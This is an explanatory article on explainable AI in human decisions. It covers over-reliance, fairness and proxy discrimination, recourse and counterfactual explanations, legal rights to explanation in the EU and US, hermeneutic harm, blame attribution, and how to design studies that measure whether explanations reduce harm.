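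Near-total agreement with the AI is a warning sign if the AI is known to make mistakes. If it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and staff agree with it in 990, they must have accepted wrong advice at least 90 times. The same agreement rate would be reassuring if the AI were wrong in only 10 cases, so the hospital has to estimate the AI's error rate independently. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* discusses a breast-screening programme in which AI triage cut radiologists' workload by about 44 per cent, and warns that errors in such settings may go unchecked when nobody reviews the explanations systematically.

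If people have to click to see explanations, it is easy to count how many go unopened. A click doesn't prove that anyone read the text, but an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read and stays open for two has probably had no effect. Staff who have to decide before they see the advice may be entering placeholders if their first answers are always the same or arrive within a second or two. The design may be at fault rather than the staff. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, argue that explanations should lead to meaningful actions. A doctor who spots a wrong laboratory value, for instance, needs a way to correct it and run the model again.

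Overrides help only if they are more common when the AI is wrong, so a high override rate is not in itself a sign of healthy scepticism. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 100 of them wrong, and staff override 100 of the 1,000. If they override right and wrong advice at the same rate, they reject 90 pieces that were right and only 10 that were wrong. The hospital can check whether overrides are more common when the AI is wrong by comparing a sample of both overridden and accepted advice with later test results or a second expert's reading. If overrides depend more on the hour of the shift or the doctor's seniority than on whether the AI was wrong, a better explanation is unlikely to solve the problem.

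## Using explanations to detect and correct discrimination

Staff may override an AI's advice more often for some groups of people than for others, which can correct discrimination or add to it. Many people hope that explanations will help correct it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) quote a claim in *Forbes* that financial companies use explainable AI to make sure their loan decisions are fair, but they found no reliable evidence that existing methods can do this.

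For a loan officer to correct a discriminatory model using explanations, an explanation must first show that a protected trait, such as race or sex, or a proxy for one, affected the applicant's score. The officer must then recognise this as unfair, and finally reverse the refusals that the trait caused while leaving the others alone. The last step is difficult because a woman whose score the model lowered because of her sex may also have debts that would justify refusing her.

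### Proxies

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait. Suppose a bank's model doesn't use race and predicts the risk of default, in per cent, as

*f* = 10 + 8*d*

where *d* is 1 if the applicant lives in a particular district and 0 if not. In group A, 20 per cent of applicants live there, and in group B, 80 per cent do. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 15, it refuses 20 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B.

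A feature attribution for any of these refusals would assign all 8 points to the district and none to race. This matches the formula, since changing an applicant's race but not their address would leave the score the same. But race may still have influenced the score. If landlords once kept members of group B out of other districts, race helped determine where people live, and therefore the scores they receive. The attribution can't reveal this because it is calculated from the applicant's address, without accounting for how the applicant came to live there.

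A large share attributed to race doesn't prove that outcomes are unfair, either. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which using a protected trait left a disadvantaged group better off. For example, if women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, a model that ignores sex will overstate women's risk.

### Perceived fairness and measured disparity

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a system is, usually in a questionnaire. Measured disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, and it can be defined in several ways. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) describe two of them in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates for all groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal acceptance rates for the qualified members of each group. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women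 qualify for a loan, and a bank approves exactly those people, it satisfies equality of opportunity but violates demographic parity.

People can miss a disparity altogether. In one experiment in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people subject to a fair model's decisions gave it an average fairness score of 18.90. When the model was clearly biased against women and in favour of men, women gave it 17.30, but men gave it 18.92, almost the same as the fair model's score.

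Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied how the type of explanation affects perceived fairness. They trained a model to predict reoffending from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with race as one of its inputs. They also trained a second version on data adjusted to remove most of the racial bias. Each of 160 online participants saw six defendants, the prediction for each and one of four kinds of explanation:

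- the weight the model gave to each input
- the reoffending rates of people who shared each of the defendant's characteristics
- the changes to the defendant's details that would have reversed the prediction
- the outcomes of similar defendants

Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. They gave lower ratings to the version trained on the unadjusted data, and to predictions that would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. The last two explanations in the list, which concern the individual defendant, made this dependence on race more visible than the general ones did. Counterfactual explanations did this most effectively, because they could show explicitly that a white defendant would have received a different prediction.

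This worked only for people who already thought it wrong to use race. About a third of participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased version as less fair. An explanation can show such people that race changed the result without giving them a reason to object.

The study also made the problem easier to notice than it would be in practice. Race affected every defendant's score, but changing it reversed the original model's prediction in only 23 of 1,015 test cases, all close to the threshold between the two predictions. Dodge and colleagues made sure that each participant saw two such cases among their six. A judge who read counterfactual explanations for six random defendants would have only about a 13 per cent chance of seeing one that mentioned race. The participants also rated fairness without making any decision that could correct the model,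 so the experiment can't show whether disparity would have fallen.

### Different explanations for the same advice

Schoeffer and colleagues measured both perceived fairness and disparity. They asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Employers make similar judgements when they search for candidates, and earlier research had found that models tend to mistake women professors for teachers.

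Everyone received the same AI recommendations. The AI was wrong about six of the biographies, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words that related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words that predicted gender, such as "she" or "husband". The researchers had trained two simple models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed, so both sets of highlights were faithful.

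People who saw the gendered words considered the AI less fair, although its mistakes were the same. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it than people who saw job-related words. But they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

The gendered highlights nevertheless reduced the disparity between men's and women's error rates, while the job-related highlights increased it. Disparity can fall even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a reader sees the gendered words, suspects bias, and changes the AI's answer from "teacher" to "professor" for two women, one of whom is a professor and the other a teacher. The first change corrects an error and the second introduces one, so accuracy stays the same.

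| | AI alone | After two overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 14 biographies | 6 | 6 |
| Women professors called teachers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors called teachers | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gap for professors | 75 points | 50 points |
| Women teachers called professors | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Men teachers called professors | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gap for teachers | 75 points | 42 points |

Both gaps shrink because the reader has corrected one mistake and made another that goes against the stereotype. Whether this reduces harm depends on how harmful each mistake is. If an employer used the labels to advertise university posts, the professor would now see suitable advertisements, but the teacher would not. The exchange could still be worthwhile if wrongly calling someone a teacher does more harm than wrongly calling someone a professor, but the explanation hasn't helped anyone find the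 people the model had misjudged.

The job-related highlights are more worrying because they made an equally biased set of recommendations look fair to readers, who then followed the stereotyped ones more often. An organisation that chose between explanations by surveying its staff about fairness would have preferred the one that increased disparity.

### When the model uses a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared a model that used gender with one that used a proxy for it. The study's 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers added either the applicant's gender or the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women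 would repay.

The researchers measured demographic parity by dividing women's approval rate by men's. The AI's ratio was 0.67, and US guidelines on discrimination treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to it. The table shows the difference the chart made.

| Effect of adding the explanation | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
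|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women's approval rate | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men's approval rate | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Women's approval rate ÷ men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

People noticed the unfairness when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed the university. Either way, they approved fewer women than people who had seen no chart. Some participants explained that they had refused a graduate of a women's college because the applicant hadn't attended a good college. They had apparently taken the low weight in the chart as information about the college.

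The rise in accuracy is misleading. To imitate historically biased records, Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders so that women repaid less often than men. Refusing more women therefore counted as more accurate.

After the first round, the researchers told all participants that the AI's approval rates had failed the 80 per cent test. Some who worked with the university model also learned which colleges mostly women attended. Among people who saw that model's charts, the ratio of women's to men's approvals rose by 0.10 with the first disclosure alone and by 0.16 with both. Without charts, neither disclosure changed the ratio significantly.

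People who had both the chart and the disclosures were not significantly fairer than people who had neither (a difference of only 0.03). The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the damage from the charts, so the improvement may not mean that explanations work once people know about the bias. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, since no group completed the second round without a disclosure.

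Knowing about a bias in general also leaves people unsure which cases to change. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to recognise discrimination from the chart. Others struggled to remember which colleges were which. One trusted the AI regardless, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A lender that knows enough to disclose the bias should fix the model if it can, although Goyal and colleagues point out that a company using another firm's model may not be able to.

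### Displaying the bias directly

Daish and colleagues designed an explanation that displays a model's ethnic bias next to its recommendation. They asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions on their own, with the model's recommendation, and with both the recommendation and the display. To measure discrimination, they gave each real defendant's criminal history to three invented people as well, so that a white man, a white woman, an African-American man and an African-American woman all had the same history. Differences in criminal history therefore could not explain why participants granted parole to one group more often than another.

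People showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they decided alone. However, the AI's recommendations were balanced by design, so following them would have reduced bias even without a display. Compared with the recommendations alone, the display improved fairness only marginally.

The researchers generated the amounts of bias in the displays with random numbers, half of them high and half low, so the displays did not describe a real model. If the displays had an effect, they may have reminded people to be fair. Such a reminder could be useful, but this experiment doesn't show whether people can use accurate information about a biased model to correct its mistakes.

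### People who avoid the explanation

In all these experiments, the researchers showed participants the explanation. Many real systems offer it on request, and a decision-maker may prefer not to know what it contains. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI* with participants who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, the main task was to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as low risk and the other as high risk.

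About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when offered one. Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid, so they shared the lender's interest in repayment. They were more likely than others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation, especially after learning that it might involve race and gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

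When the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared, so the participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. Chan interprets the behaviour as wilful ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that the AI has penalised a borrower for her race can follow its profitable advice with a clearer conscience.

Participants who saw an explanation revealing that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation. Chan's result is more encouraging than Goyal and colleagues', perhaps because a stated penalty is harder to overlook than one bar in a chart. But it does not show whether participants corrected the right cases.

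An explanation offered on request has limited effect because many officers do not open it. If 45 per cent of officers read it and would then reverse 30 per cent of their discriminatory refusals, they would reverse about 14 per cent of all such refusals. This assumes that officers who open it handle the same mix of cases as the others and would respond to it in the same way. A lender whose staff earn bonuses for repayment might do worse, because those staff have the most reason not to look. The lender could show the explanation automatically, or send it to a reviewer whose pay does not depend on the loan.

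People may also skip explanations because they underestimate their value. In a second experiment, participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since a label based on the gap would now be too pessimistic. Yet the amount people would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent. Loan officers may therefore fail to see that they most need an explanation when they have information the model lacks.

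### Checking the outcomes independently

An organisation can also issue explanations that hide discriminatory behaviour, as *Fairwashing* (2019) demonstrates with real data sets. An independent auditor doesn't have to rely on what the organisation chooses to explain. The auditor compares each group's outcomes after staff make their final decisions, and so can detect a disparity whether it came from a protected trait, a proxy or the staff themselves.

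Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants in group A and 30 of every 100 in group B. Human reviewers then read the explanations and reverse some of these errors. The table compares reviewers who reverse 20 per cent of the errors in both groups with reviewers who reverse only 10 per cent in group B because they don't notice a proxy.

| | Group A, wrongly rejected | Group B, wrongly rejected | Gap | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
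|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 30 | 20 points | 3.0 |
| 20% of errors reversed in both groups | 8 | 24 | 16 points | 3.0 |
| 20% reversed in A, 10% in B | 8 | 27 | 19 points | 3.4 |

Equally careful review of both groups narrows the gap from 20 points to 16, but a qualified applicant in group B is still three times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. When reviewers miss the proxy, the gap falls only to 19 points and the ratio rises. An organisation could then truthfully report that human review had narrowed the gap, even though it had increased group B's relative disadvantage. Auditors should therefore publish the error rates for each group as well as the difference between them.

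If reviewers reverse 20 per cent of the errors in group A, they have to reverse 73 per cent of those in group B to close the gap. If they reverse fewer than 7 per cent in group B, the gap is wider than with the AI alone, even though no applicant is worse off.

The table covers only qualified applicants. Reviewers could also narrow the gap by approving more people from group B without checking who is qualified. Some of those people would be unable to repay and might suffer from the debt, so an auditor has to count wrongful approvals too.

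Wrongful rejections are harder to count, because a lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Appeals give a poor estimate, since many refused applicants never appeal. The auditor could instead take a random sample of refusals from each group and have independent assessors judge them without seeing the AI's score, the applicant's group or obvious proxies for it. The assessors may still make mistakes or be influenced by a proxy that nobody recognised. A lender that can afford it could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, within limits that protect them from unaffordable debt, and record how many repay.

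## Explanations for the people a decision affects

An audit may show that a bank wrongly refuses loans to too many people from one group, but the people it refused still have no loan. An explanation could help them change their situation and apply again (recourse), challenge the refusal (contestability), or understand what happened. Each of these uses needs different information.

Suppose a lender calculates

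score = 2*i* − 3*m* + *t*

where *i* is income in tens of thousands of dollars, *m* is the number of late payments on record and *t* is the number of years in the current job. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant earns $40,000, has one recorded late payment and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the lender refuses her.

| What she wants | What she needs to know |
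|---|---|
| To qualify next time | Which changes within her power would add three points, and how long the lender will keep the same rule |
| To challenge the refusal | Which facts the lender recorded, how it used them, and who can reverse the decision |
| To make sense of the refusal | Why the lender judges people this way, from someone who can answer her questions |

Without the late payment, she would have scored 10. She can't undo a late payment, so this explanation is no use for recourse. But if she paid on time and the record is wrong, it is the most useful thing the lender could tell her.

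### Searching for a change that would be enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find the smallest change that would produce a different output. If *x* stands for the applicant's details, *x*′ for an altered version and *y* for the output she wants, the search looks for the *x*′ that minimises

λ[*f*(*x*′) − *y*]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

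The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. Raising λ makes the search come closer to the target. The distance *d* divides each change by how much that input typically varies between people, so that changes in dollars can be compared with changes in years. The lender can then tell the applicant the result without disclosing how the model works.

A small change in the data may still be hard or impossible to make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among actions open to the person, and minimise their cost:

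minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) ≥ 10 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *a* is a set of changes, and *A*(*x*) contains the changes this applicant could make. For models that add up weighted inputs, as the lender's does, the method can find the easiest action or show that none exists.

The applicant is three points short, and she gains a point for each extra $5,000 of income or additional year in her job. She could get a $15,000 rise, wait three years, or get a $5,000 rise and wait two years. The easiest option depends on her circumstances, which the lender doesn't know, so the lender should tell her about several.

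*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) points out that changing one thing can cause others to change. For example, if the applicant can get a rise only by moving to another employer, her years in the job go back to zero.

| Action | Income | Late payments | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| $15,000 rise in the same job | $55,000 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
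| Three more years in the same job | $40,000 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| New job paying $15,000 more | $55,000 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| New job paying $25,000 more | $65,000 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| New job paying $20,000 more, then one year's wait | $60,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

An applicant told only that earning $15,000 more would be enough might change jobs, reapply and be refused again. To prevent this, the search has to compare actions and their consequences, which requires knowing what causes what. The lender knows its own formula exactly but may not know whether this applicant could get a rise without changing jobs. It could at least add the condition "if you stay in your present job".

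Ignoring causes can also make the advice too demanding. If the formula also counted savings, the applicant might need a smaller rise in income than the one found by a search that held savings fixed, because a higher income would tend to increase savings.

Even advice that leads to approval can do harm. An applicant might stay in a job she dislikes because it raises her score, even though it doesn't make her any better able to repay. If she then got a loan she couldn't afford, she would be worse off than she was after the refusal. The lender should favor recommending changes that improve the applicant's ability to repay as well as her score.

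### When the advice fails

The lender may change its model before the applicant reapplies. If it raises the pass mark from 10 to 11 during the three years she waits, her new score of 10 will no longer be enough. The lender could advise her to aim for 12 as a safety margin, but she would then need another $10,000 of income or two more years. It could instead promise to honour its advice until a stated date. That would shift the risk to the lender, which might have to approve people under a rule it had since found to be inaccurate.

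Advice that works for one person may fail when many people follow it. Suppose the lender can fund only 100 loans a month, and the hundredth-best applicant usually scores 10. If 30 more people reach a score of 10 by following their letters, 30 people with passing scores will go without a loan. The advice may also make the formula less accurate. If people stay in their jobs only to raise their scores, job tenure may predict repayment less well, and the lender's next model may give it less weight.

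For some people, no suggested change is feasible. A retired man with a pension of $20,000 and two late payments scores 4 − 6 + 0 = −2. An unrestricted search might produce the advice to increase his income by $60,000. The lender should instead tell him that it knows of nothing he can do, so that he can look for credit elsewhere. Ustun and colleagues also used their method to audit models by estimating how many people lack recourse and how difficult recourse is for the others. If most refused pensioners have no way to qualify, the model is at fault, and better letters won't correct it.

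Recourse advice can also distract people from an error in the record. If the applicant's late payment never happened, she already qualifies and doesn't need to earn $15,000 more. A letter that mentions only her income gives her no reason to check her payment record. The lender should therefore show her the facts it used before suggesting any changes.

### Challenging a decision

A loan applicant can contest a refusal on the grounds that the lender recorded a fact wrongly, applied an unlawful rule or ignored something relevant. She may need only a copy of her record to find a wrong fact, but she would usually need data about other applicants to show that the lender discriminates through a proxy. She can point out a missing fact, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, only if she knows what the lender considered.

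She also needs a reviewer who can correct the late payment, consider the new contract or overrule the formula, because running the same formula again on the same data will always give a score of 7.

According to KFF, an American health-policy organisation, insurers running Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reconsidered on appeal. This means that insurers reversed about 96 of every 1,000 denials, at least in part.

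People probably appeal the cases they are most likely to win, which would make mistakes less common among the other 883 denials. But if more than about 11 per cent of those denials were wrong, appeals corrected fewer mistakes than they missed. A high success rate among people who appeal is therefore poor evidence that a right of appeal protects everyone.

These figures cover denials whether or not an AI system was involved, and some reversals may have followed new medical evidence. They also don't show whether clearer explanations would have led to more successful appeals. Testing that would require a trial comparing different notices.

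The equivalent measure for recourse is how many refused applicants later get a loan because of the advice. Studies of counterfactual search more often calculate how large or difficult the suggested changes are. These calculations don't show whether applicants made the changes or whether lenders then approved their loans.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to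 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The company that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in SCHUFA (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A scoring company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because its client issues the refusal.

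In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

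The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because a plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough. A company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex to explain.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the woman the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, which would have let her check whether the explanation was true. But the CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that a court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far changes in her data would have changed the result.

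According to the CJEU, the main purpose of this information is to let people express their views and contest the decision. Counterfactual explanations are often better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision. If the lender told the loan applicant only that she needed $15,000 more, she would not discover the wrongly recorded late payment. Such a letter would probably not meet the CJEU's requirements, because the explanation must also show which personal data the company used. A separate part of Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data, so she can check that they are correct.

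A company may object that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. The procedure also lets someone with more expertise than the applicant check the explanation, but it can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, more than five years before the CJEU clarified what the company had to provide.

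If a bank employee makes the final decision, Article 22 may not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* can still apply when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 contains no right to a review, so an applicant still needs another legal ground to have the decision changed.

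The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The *EU AI Act* originally set it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, citing delays in preparing standards and national enforcement. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

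On this reading, people have had the right since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, in section 1 of Chapter III, don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. An applicant who wants an explanation sooner would be wise to cite the GDPR as well, if the decision was automated.

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required a lender that refuses a credit application to send an "adverse-action notice" with the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on the rule does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender in the example could write "length of employment"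 without mentioning that three more years would be enough.

This is little help with recourse. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more useful for contesting a wrong fact. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it, such as the late payment.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew its guidance, which it can do more easily than change a regulation.

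Some philosophers doubt that a right to explanation can achieve its purpose. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Outcome audits can protect groups of applicants, as the discrimination cases suggest, but an audit that found an acceptable error rate would not reveal to an applicant that her own record was wrong, so she needs access to her data even if the philosophical objection is correct.

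### Making sense of a refusal

A person may want to know why something happened even with no prospect of recourse or a successful appeal. A prolonged and painful failure to make sense of it is the hermeneutic harm that Rebera and colleagues describe in *Hidden Risks*. They class it as a secondary harm, like the trauma that can follow a mugging.

In their account, people make sense of an event by comparing their understanding of it with their expectations of how the world works. When the two conflict, a person can revise either one. For example, a rejected job applicant might decide that his application was weaker than he thought, or that companies treat people less fairly than he thought. In one of their cases, a company tells a highly qualified applicant that an AI system rejected him on the basis of a massive number of data points that nobody can identify. He lacks the information to revise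 either belief with confidence.

Another case shows how disclosure can fail. A bank refuses a loan to a small-business owner and sends her a huge data file that she can't read. The bank's technical staff then show her some of the model's weights and thresholds, but can't tell her how particular details of her application affected the result. Rebera and colleagues warn that a bad explanation may make matters worse by showing people how little they can understand.

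In a third version, a bank manager explains the refusal using the owner's documents, answers her objections and suggests other forms of credit. The owner may come to terms with the decision even if she still thinks the bank's criteria are unfair. Rebera and colleagues argue that both the information and the manager's respectful treatment of her matter. Their example changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

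*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* suggests another reason a person may be needed. When people give reasons for a decision, they present it in a positive light from their own point of view, and they should be able to answer questions about whether it was justified. The lender's formula shows that changing jobs lowers an applicant's score, but not why it is fair to count this against her. The staff who chose the formula can at least try to explain that.

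Helping people make sense of a decision can conflict with helping them contest it. Rebera and colleagues hold that even an untrue account can help someone make sense of an event if it is coherent and fits what the person already believes. Someone may find peace by attributing a refusal to bad luck. A kind bank manager could therefore give an applicant a false explanation that persuades her to drop an appeal she would have won. A lender that measured only applicants' satisfaction with their explanations would count this as a success.

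Rebera and colleagues give an imagined example of hermeneutic harm that transparency would not prevent. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up. The pedestrian may know exactly why the car did not stop and still be unable to accept that a machine weighed her safety against other people's.

Rebera and colleagues think that a language model might meet some of people's expectations by answering questions in ordinary language, but they doubt it could meet them all, and any respect it appeared to show could be insincere. They discuss proposals to have people deliver explanations, or to keep the procedures that organisations had before they adopted AI. Either would take some of the time and money that automation saves. The cases are invented, so they show that hermeneutic harm is possible, but not how common or severe it is or how much a conversation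 would reduce it.

### Where the blame falls

People often make sense of a harm by deciding who is to blame. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that AI can disrupt how people usually regulate attitudes such as blame, and that this can cause victims hermeneutic harm. One hope is that explanations will keep responsibility with the people who build and use a system, but organisations could also use them to deflect it.

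Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested how explanations affect blame. In their first study, 209 people read about Taylor, whose job application an AI system had rejected. Some received no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. The participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the hiring company deserved.

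The sexist explanation made people blame the developer and the company more, but not the AI system. The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed any of them. Differences between the three versions accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in blame of the developer, 8 per cent for the company and 1 per cent for the AI system.

In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system gave low priority to a woman with heart attack symptoms. In some versions she received medication after an eight-hour wait, and in others she died. An explanation that cited her sex mainly increased blame of the developer, whereas her death mainly increased blame of the hospital. Explanations affected blame of the AI system only slightly.

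People therefore seem to respond to what an explanation reveals rather than to whether they receive one. This gives organisations a reason to conceal discrimination. A company whose system rejected women because of their gender but cited a lack of experience could expect less blame than one whose system disclosed the real reason. However, Lima and colleagues planned the first study to detect only medium-sized effects, so an ordinary explanation might still shift blame a little. An earlier study they cite found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

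Nobody in these studies rated how much blame Taylor herself deserved. Recourse advice could affect this, because a letter saying that an applicant needs $15,000 more presents the refusal as a problem for her to solve. She may conclude that she failed, even if the lender's formula is unreasonable. The lender could reduce this risk by also giving her its reasons for the rule and a way to challenge it.

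The AI systems in these stories also made the decisions themselves, so the studies did not test whether explanations shift blame onto an employee who follows an AI's advice. An organisation could argue that a loan officer who saw the explanation should have noticed the AI's mistake. That would be unfair if the explanation did not reveal the mistake, or if the officer lacked the time to check it or the authority to overrule the system. An investigator should therefore establish what the officer could have known and done before treating a displayed explanation as evidence of fault.

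## Designing a study that measures harm

Before an organisation blames an employee for missing an AI's mistake, it can test whether the explanation helps people notice such mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The hospital wants to know whether adding explanations would reduce harm to patients. It should settle five things, in this order, before it collects any results:

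1. which groups to compare
2. which cases to show, and how often the AI is wrong in them
3. who takes part
4. which outcome decides the result
5. how many decisions the study needs

### Choosing the comparison

The most complete design randomly assigns people to four groups. One group decides without AI, one gets the AI's advice without an explanation, one gets the advice with a real explanation, and one gets the advice with an empty explanation, which only restates the advice. The table shows invented results for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

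| Group | Wrong answers when the AI is wrong | Wrong answers when the AI is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 25% | 74.5% |
| Advice alone | 70% | 5% | 88.5% |
| Advice and empty explanation | 75% | 4% | 88.9% |
| Advice and real explanation | 60% | 7% | 87.7% |

Explained advice raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points compared with no AI, but advice without explanations raised it by 14.0 points, so the whole gain came from the advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive outcomes, but that comparison cannot show whether explanations help.

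Each pair of groups isolates something different:

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Change in wrong answers when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone against no AI | The advice | +40 points |
| Real explanation against advice alone | Adding the explanation | −10 points |
| Empty explanation against advice alone | The mere presence of an explanation | +5 points |
| Real explanation against empty explanation | What the explanation tells people | −15 points |
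| Real explanation against no AI | Advice and explanation together | +30 points |

Here the content of the explanation helped people reject wrong advice, but simply being shown an explanation made them more trusting, which cancelled a third of the benefit. The hospital might therefore get better results by presenting the same content less impressively.

Experiments have found that an explanation can influence people merely by being present. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites a finding that even a meaningless number offered as an explanation can make both AI experts and other people trust a system too much. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI. Yet most of the studies reviewed in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and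 Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) used only a no-explanation group as their baseline.

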